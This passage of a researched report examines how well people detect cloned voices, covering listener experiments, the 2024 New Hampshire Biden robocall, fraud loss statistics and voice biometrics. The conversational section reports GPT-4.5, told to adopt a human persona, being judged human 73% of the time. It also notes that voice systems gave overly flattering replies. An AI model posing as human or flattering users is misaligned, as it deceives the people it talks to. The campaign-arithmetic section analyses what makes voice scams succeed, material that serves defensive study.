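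Barrington and colleagues also tested how well the clones passed for the people they copied. Another 304 listeners heard two clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices might be AI-generated. To make the task fair, the researchers used software to match each speaker with the most similar other voice in the collection.

| Pair | Median share of "same person" answers |
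|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A real clip and that speaker's clone | 83% |
| Real clips of two similar speakers | 11% |
| Two clips of the same clone | 100% |

The clones were convincing but imperfect copies. About 59% of listeners answered "same" every time they heard two real clips of one speaker, but only 27% did so every time one of the two clips was a clone. The last row shows that listeners had little trouble matching two clips of the same clone, which suggests that a clone differs from the original voice in a consistent way rather than varying randomly from clip to clip.

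A larger study from November 2026, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), appears much less favourable to cloning. It collected 124,876 same-or-different judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. The clips, taken from interviews and podcasts, averaged 11.6 seconds. The clones came from Cartesia, a competitor of ElevenLabs. In 41% of answers, listeners judged a clone and a real recording of its source to be different people.

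Tang and Groh also provide a baseline for this figure. When listeners heard two real recordings of one speaker from different occasions, they answered that the speakers were different people 31% of the time. A person's voice sounds different depending on mood, health, company and microphone, and strangers often mistake this variation for a different speaker. When both clips came from the same recording, about 9% of answers were "different". Listeners compared each clone with a different recording from the one used to make it, so 31% is the right baseline, and cloning added about ten percentage points to it.

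The same baseline explains much of the difference from Berkeley. The Berkeley speakers recorded all their clips for one survey, presumably on the same equipment, which makes two real clips easy to match. The studies can be compared by how far a clone moves listeners from their answer for a similar stranger towards their answer for the real person. At Berkeley the figures were 11% for a stranger, 83% for a clone and 100% for the real speaker, so the clone covered about four-fifths of the distance. In VIPBench they were 26%, 59% and 69%, so the clone covered about three-quarters. The products, listeners and statistics differ, but the clones seem to have been about equally good at imitating their targets.

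Some VIPBench clones were much better than others. A majority of listeners rejected 26% of the clone pairs, compared with 17% of pairs of real recordings from different occasions, while some clones were accepted by nearly everyone. An average across clones therefore understates the risk from a person who makes several clones and uses the best one. The study is also limited because ten listeners gave 30% of the judgments and most clone pairs had only about ten judgments each. Listeners were also not asked whether a voice was AI-generated, so a listener who heard "a different person" may still have believed that the person was human.

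Tang and Groh compared the listeners with software that recognises speakers. They set each program so that it was as likely to match clips of two different people as to reject two clips of the same person. If matching a clone to its source counts as correct, the four best programs erred on less than 2% of pairs of real clips recorded on different occasions, and on 3% to 5% of pairs that included a clone. The software thus accepted nearly all clones as the speaker, including many that people heard as somebody else. A developer who relied on similarity scores from such software would conclude that a clone matched its target long before human listeners agreed.

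### Clones of accented speakers

Both 2025 experiments used voices that suited the product. Lavan and colleagues chose only speakers whose accents ElevenLabs' Voice Design tool offered, and 36 of the 40 were American or British. They limited the British group to speakers from the south and south-east of England or with a standard southern accent. The results may not hold for speakers with strong regional accents.

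Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined this question in Mandarin in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*. They cloned the voices of 20 speakers from a collection of heavily accented speech and 20 from a collection of standard speech, using ElevenLabs, MiniMax and AnyVoice and about 20 seconds of audio per speaker. Sixty-seven native speakers rated, from 1 to 5, how much each clone sounded like its original and how easy the originals and clones were to understand.

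Overall, listeners rated clones of accented speakers as less similar to their originals than clones of standard speakers. The difference was clear for AnyVoice (p = 0.011) and MiniMax (p = 0.019) but not for ElevenLabs (p = 0.60). ElevenLabs' clones also received lower similarity ratings overall than the other two products' clones, so this result does not show that it handles accents better. Its clones may have lost so much of the speaker's voice in both groups that accent made little further difference.

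The clones were also easier to understand than the original speakers, and the gain was larger for accented speech. Yang and colleagues suggest that the systems weaken accents, which makes the words clearer but removes part of what identifies the speaker. Five speaker recognition programs did not detect this effect, showing no reliable difference between the accented and standard groups once the researchers allowed for how much each person's own recordings varied.

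The two groups of speakers came from different collections, so recording conditions or speaking style could account for some of the difference. The study may also understate how much the accent matters to people who know it. Yang and colleagues excluded listeners from the same broad dialect region as the accented speakers to keep familiarity from affecting the ratings. But a fraudster who clones an accented speaker's voice to call their relatives will often reach people from that region, who are likely to notice if the accent has faded.

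## Simulated scam calls and listeners who are not warned

In the detection experiments so far, listeners knew that some of the voices were fake, and their only task was to judge them. Someone who answers the telephone usually has no such warning and is busy with what the caller wants. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) argues that a synthetic voice can do much less harm if listeners can reliably recognise it. That is true only if listeners think to ask whether the voice is synthetic during the call.

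### Sixteen scam calls

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026, *Can You Tell It's AI?*) played listeners scam calls instead of neutral sentences, but still warned them. In two of the four scripts, a bank and a tax office reported trouble with an account. In the other two, a lottery and a game show announced a prize. Two generic AI voices from the company Play.ht and two American men read two scripts each, every script once calmly and once urgently, making eight synthetic and eight human clips. Twenty-two people in the United States heard all 16 and answered "AI", "human" or "unsure".

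The listeners were right on 6 of 16 clips on average, or 37.5%. Bhatti and colleagues conclude that they did reliably worse than guessing, but they counted every "unsure" as a wrong answer, so someone who guessed on some clips and answered "unsure" on the rest would also be expected to score below 50%. The paper does not give the number of "unsure" answers, but its table of the most common answer to each clip implies that there were between 41 and 70 out of 352. Without them, listeners were right between 42% and 47% of the time. A score of 47% is compatible with guessing, while 42% would suggest that they heard a difference but mistook which voice was which.

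The reported average d′ of about 0 is a better summary, because "unsure" answers lower both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. But with 22 people and eight clips of each kind, chance alone would make the 90% interval extend about 0.2 on either side of the average, so the study is too small to show equivalence within a bound of 0.2. It also compares only two synthetic voices with the voices of two men. One participant got 14 of the 16 clips right, and someone guessing would do at least that well about once in 480 tries.

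The human readers contributed as much to this result as the synthetic voices did. "AI" was the most common answer for five of the eight human clips. For the bank script, 73% of listeners thought the calm synthetic version was human, and 68% thought the urgent human version was AI. People reading from a script can sound mechanical, and fraudsters often read from scripts too.

Bhatti and colleagues coded 315 remarks from listeners' explanations of their answers. The largest group, with 112 remarks, concerned interruptions to the flow of speech, such as filler words, hesitations, stuttering and breaths. Listeners treated these as signs of a human, and often treated a smooth, clear or monotonous voice as a machine. But the researchers had written the same "uh", "um" and false starts into the scripts for both kinds of voice, so the words themselves did not distinguish the two, and a fraudster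 can script them too. Some listeners ignored the sound and reasoned that banks use automated calls.

Nine of the 22 had taken cybersecurity training. They averaged 6.4 correct answers and the others about 5.7, a negligible difference in a group this small.

Bhatti and colleagues describe the clips as 10 to 15 seconds long, but the scripts they print run to about 80 words or more, which would take at least twice as long to read aloud. It is therefore unclear whether listeners heard the caller ask for a card number, a request that would reveal the scam whoever was speaking. Someone who doesn't recognise a generic AI voice could still hang up because of that request, but a scam that uses a clone of a relative's voice works only if the listener accepts the voice.

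### Listeners who expected a game

*Comprehensive multiparametric analysis of human deepfake speech recognition* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in the Czech Republic in which listeners were not warned about synthetic speech. The researchers told 31 participants that the study was testing how convenient voice messages are, and asked them at the start to report anything out of the ordinary. Each participant then played a game over WhatsApp. A narrator sent five voice messages, each with three statements about a country, and the participant replied with the false one. One of the five messages used a clone of the narrator's voice.

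Nobody reacted to the fake during the game, though one person asked to hear it again before answering the question like everyone else. When the researchers asked in a questionnaire afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual, 13 people mentioned poorer sound quality and one described a specific sign of a fake. The researchers then told them that at least one message was synthetic, and 26 of the 31 picked out the fake and no other message.

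The researchers had made the clone with YourTTS, a free program, by converting a woman's speech into the male narrator's voice. Twelve people who worked with deepfakes rated it 3 out of 5, or "fair". So most participants could hear the difference but did not conclude that the voice was fake. About a third said that they had not considered that the recording might be fraudulent, that they had concentrated on finding the false fact, or that they expected voice messages to sound poor.

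Malinka and colleagues list their detection rate of 3.2%, one person in 31, in a table beside the 70% to 80% found in earlier studies. These figures are hard to compare because the 3.2% counts people who volunteered an explanation, while the earlier figures come from people who had to choose an answer. The 84% who found the fake after the reveal also had an easier task than listeners who judge single clips, since they could compare five messages by the same narrator. The study had no control group that received five genuine messages, one of them with poor sound, so it is unclear how many people would have complained about the quality of a genuine message.

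The sample was also small and young, with an average age of 22, and many participants worked in IT. None of the 31 people reacted, but the true share who would react could still be as high as 9%. An urgent request for money might also make listeners suspicious in a way that a game about capital cities does not.

Even so, if the threshold concerns people who are not expecting a fake, a mediocre clone from a free program had already crossed it in this setting by 2024. Most of the experiments on better clones instead measure how well people detect fakes when they are trying to.

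### Marking the suspicious seconds

Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, tested whether it matters how strong a warning is and whether other information supports or undercuts it. They asked 47 native English speakers in the United States to act as moderators for a fictional social network and mark any part of a clip that sounded artificial. Of the 20 clips, five were real, five were fully synthetic, and ten were real recordings with synthetic pieces spliced in.

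The experiment varied three things. About half the participants read that they were evaluating a groundbreaking technology, and the rest read that a hostile actor was targeting users. Before each clip, participants saw either pleasant or unpleasant pictures, depending on their group. A random half of the clips carried the label "This originates from a verified source", whether or not they were real.

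The researchers divided each clip into windows of a fifth of a second and checked which ones listeners had marked.

| | Share of windows marked as artificial |
|---|---|
| Real clips | 3.6% |
| Fully synthetic clips | 8.3% |
| Spliced clips, real parts | 11.4% |
| Spliced clips, synthetic parts | 29.3% |

Erscoi and Kinnunen describe the 8.3% as below chance, but chance is not 50% when listeners mark nothing by default. A listener who thought a whole ten-second clip was fake could also mark a single moment, which would cover only about 5% of the clip. The marked shares imply a d′ of about 0.4 for fully synthetic against real clips and about 0.7 within spliced clips, where listeners can compare the synthetic speech with a real voice. Listeners could hear some difference but were very reluctant to mark anything.

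The paper's finding that the group never correctly classified a fully synthetic clip depends on the scoring rule. A clip counted as fully synthetic only if marks covered more than 70% of it, and the group's verdict on all five fully synthetic clips was "partially synthetic". If the question had been whether a clip contained any synthetic speech, the group would have been right about all five, and about four of the five real clips.

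None of the three manipulations had a reliable effect on how much synthetic speech listeners marked, but this does not show that framing and labels are harmless. The 90% interval for the framing effect runs from about 10 percentage points less synthetic speech marked to 6 points more, which is wide given that listeners marked only 19% on average. Listeners also spent about half a minute less on each clip with the "verified source" label. All listeners were told to look for artificial speech, so none were unsuspecting, even under the friendliest framing.

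Listeners also rated fully synthetic clips clearly lower for quality than real ones, and some of the Czech participants had likewise complained of poor sound. In both experiments, many people who noticed a fault did not take it as a sign that the voice was synthetic.

### Language, spontaneous speech and sound quality

The listener's language can make the difference between hearing a fake and guessing. The Spanish and Japanese experiment by San Segundo and colleagues, in which 54 people were right 59% of the time, shows this better than its average suggests. All listeners heard ten-second clips in both languages, and almost none of them knew the other one. The researchers made the clones with ElevenLabs from one or two minutes of speech, produced at least three versions of each and kept the best. These are the d′ values calculated from the published rates:

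| | Own language, audiobooks | Own language, interviews | Foreign language, audiobooks | Foreign language, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish listeners | 0.36 | 1.31 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Japanese listeners | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

Japanese listeners could not tell real Spanish speech from synthetic at all, and mistook more than 60% of the fakes for real speech. This is consistent with Mai and colleagues, who found no difference between English and Mandarin, because they tested speakers of each language in that language.

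Understanding a language may matter more for detecting cloned speech than having grown up with it. In a second experiment, Malinka and colleagues played pairs of real and cloned clips in Czech and Slovak, which speakers of either language can understand. Czech speakers picked out about 91% of the fakes in both languages and Slovak speakers about 84%, so neither group did better in its own language.

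Spontaneous speech helped the Spanish listeners, as it had helped the listeners tested by Barrington and colleagues. *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025) reported that their accuracy rose from 55% on audiobooks to 66% on interviews. But the Japanese listeners gained almost nothing from interviews in Japanese, where they were more likely than with audiobooks to accept both real and fake clips as real. The advice to keep a suspicious caller talking may therefore work better for some listeners than for others. Each figure in the table is based on only ten real and ten synthetic clips, so a few unusually good or bad clones could also explain the difference.

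The effect of telephone sound on detection is less clear. Bhatti and colleagues did not send their clips through a phone line. Lancaster University's public quiz includes telephone-quality clips, but the university publishes only total scores. An ordinary phone line removes the highest and lowest frequencies, which should hide some flaws in a clone and make real voices sound less natural, so d′ probably falls.

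Indirect evidence comes from Malinka and colleagues, whose participants picked out 91.5% of the fakes with headphones and 81.4% with loudspeakers. But participants chose their own equipment, and men scored 17 points higher than women, so the headphone and loudspeaker groups may have differed in other ways. The quality of the fake mattered little. Software scored each clone on likeness and sound quality, and accuracy fell only from 88% for the worst group of clones to 85% for the best. Listeners had a real recording of the same words to compare with each fake, so they could hear the difference even in the best group.

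### Voices the listener knows

The most worrying calls imitate somebody the listener knows. Knowing a voice ought to help, since the listener has years of speech to compare with the clone, but the evidence is mixed. San Segundo and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Wenger and colleagues in which listeners were about 80% accurate for famous voices, but hearing a voice briefly beforehand did not improve accuracy. In San Segundo and colleagues' own study, Spanish listeners were right 76.7% of the time about Spanish celebrities they said they knew and 73.9% of the time about the others, a difference that was not significant. The researchers did not check whether listeners could recognise the voices.

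Some listeners did use what they knew. One rejected a clone because the celebrity speaks Andalusian Spanish and the clone spoke Castilian. Spanish listeners mentioned regional accents six times and were right each time. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* describes a similar effect in an experiment where listeners found clones of people with voice disorders easier to detect than clones of healthy speakers, apparently because the system had smoothed out the disorder.

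Knowing the speaker can also mislead listeners. *Synthetic Celebs, Fabricated Family*, from the research centre CREST, reports that people who heard familiar celebrities relied on a subjective judgment of the speaker as well as on the voice. A mother may catch a perfect clone because she thinks her son would never ask her for money, or excuse a poor one because she thinks he always gets into trouble.

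The study closest to a real family scam is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), presented at the New Security Paradigms Workshop. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloned one person's voice and called the other from what appeared to be the first person's number. They found the combination of voice and number highly persuasive. Participants thought it would work particularly well in a family emergency, and the only immediate defence they saw was a code word agreed in advance.

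The study reports no detection rate, and a rate based on seven pairs would mean little. It also can't separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the caller ID. If a call seems to come from a daughter's phone, the listener may attribute the flaws in even a bad imitation to a poor connection.

A larger experiment could separate them. It could recruit pairs of acquaintances, as *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices* (Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan, 2025) did to compare clones of the listener's own voice, a friend's and a stranger's. It could borrow its cover story from Malinka and colleagues. Some participants would get a call from a clone of their friend's voice and others from the real friend, with either a known or an unknown number. Without the calls from real friends, the researchers could not tell detection from general suspicion. They would need consent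 to deceive people about someone they care for, which may explain why the existing study is so small.

### Holding a conversation

Fraudsters can send a recording, but on most calls they have to respond to what the other person says. A voice agent, a system that listens and replies in speech, has to choose suitable words, say them in a suitable tone and start speaking at the right moment.

Language models can already pass as human in text conversations. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then said which was the human. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a human persona. That implies a d′ of about −0.9, so judges noticed a difference but misread it. Instructions seem to matter, too. According to UC San Diego's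 *AI can seem more human than real humans*, judges chose GPT-4o, the baseline model, only about 21% of the time.

Speech was much harder for the systems of 2025. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues recorded 28 people in conversations of 20 seconds to a minute with nine voice systems, including those of OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies. In an online game, 397 people listened to these recordings and to conversations between two humans, and judged whether the second speaker was human. They judged the systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, and real people 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

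The researchers had removed many cues that might have identified the systems. They discarded conversations in which a system said it was an AI, evened out the pauses between turns, and left out many human conversations with interruptions, which the systems could not imitate. Judges still distinguished the systems from humans with a d′ of about 1.5, calculated from the rates on the test recordings.

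Li and colleagues also built conversations from written dialogue and two text-to-speech programs, with gaps of about a fifth of a second between turns. Judges took these for human 36% of the time, more often than they did most of the live systems, and d′ falls to about 0.9. The sound of the voice therefore explains only part of the failure. When other listeners rated the recordings, the live systems came close to humans on logic, memory and pronunciation. They did worse on rhythm, stress, emotion and fillers such as "um", and their replies were too formal and too flattering. For example, Li and colleagues suggest that a model might respond to a plan for five days in Korea with "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!"

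Li and colleagues count a system as passing if judges call it human more than half the time. This is a poor threshold because judges could still distinguish a passing system from real people. In English, where judges called real people human 87% of the time, a system called human 55% of the time would pass, yet the judges' d′ would be about 1.0. The judgments also date from September 2025 or earlier, which is already old for such a fast-moving technology.

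The judges listened to conversations without taking part, so they could not test a speaker with questions or notice how long the speaker took to answer them. Timing replies is hard for a simple voice agent, which waits for silence before it speaks. If the wait is too short, the agent interrupts callers who pause to think, but a longer wait delays every answer. Newer "full-duplex" systems listen and speak at the same time, which lets them say "mm-hm" while the other person talks, or stop when interrupted.

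*An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes the standard tests of these skills. One measures how often a system wrongly starts speaking during a pause and how often it correctly starts at the end of a sentence. Another measures how many seconds the system takes to stop and to reply when the user interrupts it, or when a third person talks to the user while it is speaking. These tests show whether a system's timing is good, but nobody judges whether the system is human. *DuplexGen* (2026) points out that a system trained on human conversations may learn general habits of timing without learning what people expect in a particular situation. Even with good average timing, it may therefore sound strange if it responds to "Mum, I've had an accident" after a pause that would suit a chat about holidays.

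On a real call, a fraudster can blame slow answers on the connection, or avoid them by doing the talking themselves through voice conversion. The weakness of voice agents therefore protects people mainly against automated calls.

People may also comply with a caller they doubt. Bhatti and colleagues cite work by Tu and colleagues on ordinary telephone scams, in which people often complied despite voicing suspicion. They also cite Figueiredo and colleagues, whose automated calling system, ViKing, used a language model and synthetic speech to obtain sensitive information from a substantial share of participants. Counting such disclosures measures harm more directly than asking listeners whether the voice was human, but it doesn't measure how much the voice contributed.

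### If one call in 1,000 is synthetic

Half the clips in a typical experiment are synthetic, but a far smaller share of telephone calls are. Suppose that one call in 1,000 is synthetic, and a listener has a hit rate of 0.70 and a false alarm rate of 0.30. In 100,000 calls, the listener correctly suspects 70 of the 100 synthetic ones and wrongly suspects 29,970 of the 99,900 genuine ones. Only about 0.2% of the 30,040 suspected calls are synthetic.

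In general, if b is the share of calls that are synthetic, the chance that a suspected call really is synthetic is

(hit rate × b) ÷ [hit rate × b + false alarm rate × (1 − b)].

When a listener judges a voice to be synthetic, the odds that it is synthetic are multiplied by the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, here about 2.3. Odds of 1 to 999 become 1 to 428. The rates that Müller and Choong measured in their 2026 game, 71% and 36%, give almost the same result. For half of these judgments to be right, a listener with a hit rate of 0.70 would need a false alarm rate of about 0.07%, which means a d′ of about 3.7, far higher than any group of listeners achieved in these experiments.

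Trusting every call gives 99.9% accuracy, so a listener who cared only about accuracy should never answer "synthetic". This makes the Czech participants seem less careless for saying nothing. Most people have heard thousands of poor recordings of real voices and few clones, so they are usually right to blame bad sound on a bad microphone.

At odds of 1 to 428 that a suspicious call is fraudulent, acting on the suspicion is worthwhile if being deceived would do more than 428 times as much harm as doubting a genuine caller. Hanging up on a daughter in trouble can do serious harm. Ringing her back on her usual number takes a minute, while a successful fraud can cost thousands of pounds.

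The content of a call can also change the odds that the voice is synthetic far more than the sound does. Suppose that one in ten calls in which a relative urgently asks for money is synthetic. If the same listener thinks the voice is fake, the chance that it is fake rises from 10% to 21%. If the listener thinks it is real, the chance that it is fake is still 4.5%, which is high enough to justify calling back.

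## The 2024 New Hampshire robocall and voice-cloning fraud

Synthetic speech can cause harm before listeners lose the ability to detect it. The New Hampshire robocall, the best-documented use of a cloned voice to deceive the public, came nine months before the London experiment of late 2024, in which listeners could barely tell clones of short read sentences from real recordings.

### A robocall in President Biden's voice

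On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state received a robocall. A voice like President Joe Biden's dismissed the primary as a Republican trick and told Democrats to "save" their vote for November.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, reconstructed the operation from emails, payment records and interviews. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the political consultant Steve Kramer wrote the script and emailed it to an acquaintance at 8:57 on the Saturday morning. The acquaintance, whom Barrington and colleagues identify as the magician Paul Carpenter, made two versions of the recording with ElevenLabs' software and sent them back at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150. ElevenLabs offered instant voice cloning for as little as $5 a month.

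Kramer wanted the caller ID to show a New Hampshire number because he thought local people would be more likely to answer it. He found one in campaign finance filings. It belonged to a former state party chair who was leading an effort to get voters to write in Biden's name. Kramer then gave a calling company, Voice Broadcasting, a list of likely Democratic voters and told it to start at 6:15 p.m. By 7:12 it had placed 9,581 calls. Barrington and colleagues mention an estimate of tens of thousands of recipients, but the FCC's lower number comes from the companies that handled the calls.

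The false number exposed the operation almost at once. At about 6:17 p.m. the former party chair got a call from a man who had just received a "political call" from that number, and by about eight o'clock ten more calls had come from strangers. One woman said that President Biden had called her, and she asked to be taken off the list. She was following the last sentence of the recording, added by Voice Broadcasting in a different voice, which told people to call the number if they wanted no more calls. The former chair reported the matter to the state attorney general the next morning. An industry group then traced the calls back through the telephone companies. Carpenter went public on 23 February, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later.

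Those eleven callbacks were one for every 870 calls. A mass campaign can therefore collapse even if very few people notice anything odd, because one alert person can warn all the others. Someone who gets a fraudulent call meant only for them doesn't have that protection.

No one knows how many recipients believed the recording or stayed home because of it. The FCC did not have to find out, because the law on false caller ID requires an intent to defraud but no proof that anyone acted on the message. Kramer denied reducing turnout and pointed out that Biden had won easily as a write-in candidate (Fortune, 2024). The call may still have kept some Biden voters at home, but the documented harm is the confusion of the people who called back and the day and a half that the former party chair spent correcting the message.

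The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It verified 3,000 of the calls, set a penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the offence was grave. The fine was for the false caller ID, so a human impressionist using the same number would have broken the same rule. Lingo Telecom, which put the calls onto the network, settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers and authenticate caller IDs more strictly.

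In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 charges of impersonating a candidate, although he admitted organising the calls. Ramer (2025) reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that Kramer's lawyers called the primary a meaningless straw poll, to which the voter suppression law did not apply, because the national party had not sanctioned it. They also argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. None of these arguments concerned how real the voice sounded. Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI, and told the Associated Press that he would not pay the fine.

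Kramer, however, lost a civil case over the robocall by default because he never appeared in court. According to the League of Women Voters, one of the plaintiffs, the judgment against him awards damages to three voters and permanently bars him from sending deceptive AI-generated political robocalls. Two of the calling companies acknowledged in the *Consent Judgment* (2025) that the robocall could have intimidated voters.

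### What listeners could have heard

Listeners asked to judge such voices could still do better than chance. In a paper published in March 2025, Barrington and colleagues tested the same company's cloning product and found that people caught about three clones in five. Longer clips were easier to judge in their experiment, so the 40-second robocall should have been easier to catch than their clips, which averaged about five seconds. Biden's voice was also far more familiar than the strangers' voices in the test. Barrington and colleagues cite work by Groh and colleagues in which people told fabricated political speeches from real ones at least 80% of the time when they watched the video. With the audio alone, they did worse but still better than chance.

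A New Hampshire voter who wondered whether the voice was synthetic would thus have had a fair chance of judging correctly. But few had any reason to wonder, and the unwarned Czech listeners in the previous section did not question a much poorer clone.

### Frauds with a cloned voice, or perhaps without one

Claims of fraud by cloned voice go back at least to 2019. That August, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the head of a British energy firm had sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary after a caller he took for his boss at the German parent company told him to. He thought he recognised his boss's slight accent and way of speaking. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, told the newspaper that the caller had used AI, but did not name the firm. The report included no recording or technical analysis, so the caller may have been a good mimic. Players in the 2021 listening game distinguished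 real clips from those made by 2019-era systems fairly well, with a d′ of 1.21, which makes a convincing live clone in 2019 less likely, though the executive was not listening for one.

Recent cases are more plausible because the tools are better, but the evidence is often just as thin. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who got a call, apparently from an acquaintance named Ajoy, saying that a relative was in hospital and needed money. Within an hour he had sent 95,990 rupees, roughly $1,000. The real Ajoy then told him that he had never called. Somebody had clearly impersonated Ajoy, but the claim that his voice was cloned rests on the caller having sounded exactly like him. CaraComp's *Deepfake Attack* (2026) attributes a loss of €95 million at the Italian bank Fideuram to a call in a cloned voice. CaraComp sells face recognition software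 and has an interest in such stories, so the claim needs confirmation from the bank or the police.

The robocall is much better documented than any of these frauds. Kramer left a recording, emails and a record of payment, and the man who made the audio confessed. The only evidence of a live call is usually the memory of the victim, who has good reason to describe the imitation as perfect.

### What the official loss figures count

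Neither of the main US sources separates cloned voices from other kinds of impersonation. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records $20.9 billion in losses reported to the bureau's internet crime centre in 2025. It labels 22,364 complaints as related to AI, which means only that they mentioned AI. Those complaints account for $893 million in losses, or about 4% of the total. Investment scams make up $632 million of that, and in these scams AI may have written chat messages or produced a celebrity's face.

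The closest figure for losses to voice cloning is the "over $5 million" lost to distress scams, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble. That is about one dollar in every 4,000 of the losses reported to the centre. The FBI describes cloning as the method in these scams but does not say how many were confirmed to involve a synthetic voice. Businesses lost another $30 million to scams involving AI, a category that counts machine-written emails and cloned voices together.

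These figures could be too high or too low. The FBI notes that many victims of investment scams do not realise that AI was involved. Someone deceived by a caller posing as a relative usually learns of the impersonation by speaking to the real relative, and may then blame AI even if the caller was a human on a bad line. There is also no trend to examine, at least for people over 60, because the FBI did not record AI involvement in their complaints in 2023 or 2024.

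The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, collects a wider range of complaints. It received over a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion, nearly 20% more than the year before (FTC, 2026). It gives no separate figure for scams using AI. Reports of people posing as government agencies rose by 40%, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls, which don't involve a voice. Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025* puts losses to fake businesses at nearly $1 billion and to fake government agencies at about $920 million. The FBI and FTC totals cannot be added because a victim may complain to both. India has no separate official figure for voice cloning either, according to Seth.

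Consultants' forecasts are far higher. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* quotes a Deloitte projection that AI-enabled fraud losses will grow from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. Steady growth between those figures would put 2025 losses at about $22 billion, more than the FBI recorded for all internet crime. Many victims never file a complaint, which explains part of the gap, but it is worth checking how Deloitte arrived at its 2023 figure before using the projection.

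### The arithmetic of a campaign

A fraudster's results depend on more than how many people notice the fake. In the simplest model,

successes = calls × share of listeners who do not notice × share of those who then comply.

Suppose that 1% of the people who notice nothing go on to pay.

| | Calls | Clone unnoticed | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 40% | 40 |
| Better voice | 10,000 | 50% | 50 |
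| Nobody ever notices | 10,000 | 100% | 100 |
| Calls cost a tenth as much | 100,000 | 40% | 400 |
| Better voice and cheaper calls | 100,000 | 50% | 500 |

If the share of cloned voices that go unnoticed rises from 40% to 50%, the fraudster's successes rise by a quarter. A tenfold fall in the cost of a call lets the fraudster make ten times as many calls for the same money. Better voices can multiply successes by at most two and a half from the 40% starting point, because the unnoticed share cannot exceed 100%. In practice the limit is lower, since listeners doubt some real voices too.

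The tenfold gain is optimistic, however, because the first 10,000 numbers are probably the best prospects. If the other 90,000 people comply half as often, successes rise to 220 instead of 400, which is still far more than a better voice could achieve.

Cheaper cloning helps robocallers less than family scammers, because a robocall needs one recording, however many people hear it, while a family scam needs a new voice for every target. Kramer's $150 recording cost about 1.6 cents for each call placed. If a campaign has $1,000 and spends $150 on the recording and two cents on each call, it can place 42,500 calls. Cutting the price of the recording to $15 raises that to 49,250, a gain of 16%, compared with 25% from the better voice. The largest saving would come from replacing the person who does the talking, but the voice agents of 2025 were still poor at passing for human in conversation.

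Targeting affects the last term of the formula. Kramer's list of likely Democratic voters raised the share of recipients to whom the message applied, and the false caller ID raised the share who would pick up. If better information about the victim's family raises compliance from 1% to 3%, successes triple without any change to the audio.

Synthetic voice attacks on banks seem to have grown faster than better voices alone could explain. ABA Banking Journal (2026), published by the American Bankers Association, reports that such attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024. If at least 5% of clones went unnoticed in 2023, perfectly realistic voices could have multiplied successful attacks by at most twenty, and nothing in the listening experiments suggests a change close to that size in one year. The journal links the threat to cheaper tools, and banks may also have started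 to look harder for such attacks.

Making a cloned voice more realistic matters most when the listener is on guard. If a trained bank employee who expects fakes misses only 5% of them, a voice realistic enough to fool the employee half the time succeeds ten times as often. Such an attack needs few calls and can bring in millions, so its cost hardly matters. Human inability to detect clones therefore better predicts the risk to a bank's payments desk than the risk of another New Hampshire robocall.

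### Whether the threshold comes too late

Critics of the threshold can point out that the robocall and the distress scams happened while warned listeners could still detect synthetic speech at better than chance. They can argue that indistinguishability is the wrong trigger for a safety rule, because harm depends at least as much on cost, reach and targeting. The arithmetic supports them on mass campaigns, since successes rise smoothly as detection gets worse, with no jump when d′ reaches zero.

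A defender of the threshold could reply that it would still be useful if it came after the first frauds but before most of the damage, and that $5 million is very little beside $20.9 billion. The FBI's figures are too crude to settle this, but they do weaken the claim that cloned voices had already caused a disaster by 2025.

The threshold could also reasonably serve as the latest date to stop treating a familiar voice as proof of identity and to drop the advice to listen carefully. Once listeners cannot tell clones from real voices, practice is futile, and a company can no longer excuse a payment by saying that the clerk knew the director's voice. But the advice should be dropped much earlier, because someone who catches 70% of fakes still accepts three in ten, and may feel safer for having listened. Calling back on a saved number, which Seth recommends, works no matter how good the clone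 is.

### Voice as a password

Some banks let customers identify themselves by telephone using software that compares their voice with a stored recording. Human listeners play no part in this check, so their ability to detect cloned voices is a poor guide to when it fails. The best speaker recognition programs in VIPBench accepted nearly all clones, even though people rejected many of them. A rule that took effect only once clones fooled people would therefore come too late for these systems.

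In an early public demonstration, the journalist Joseph Cox got through his own bank's voice check with a clone made with ElevenLabs' software, Biometric Update reported in February 2023. In February 2024, ABA Banking Journal wrote that voice had a reputation as one of the most vulnerable forms of biometric identification. Senapati's *From Voice to Device Biometrics* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in July 2025 that it was "crazy" that some institutions still accepted a voiceprint and that AI had "fully defeated" it. Altman was right about voiceprints used alone. A bank can add a program that looks for signs of synthesis, although such programs perform worse on speech from unfamiliar synthesis systems.

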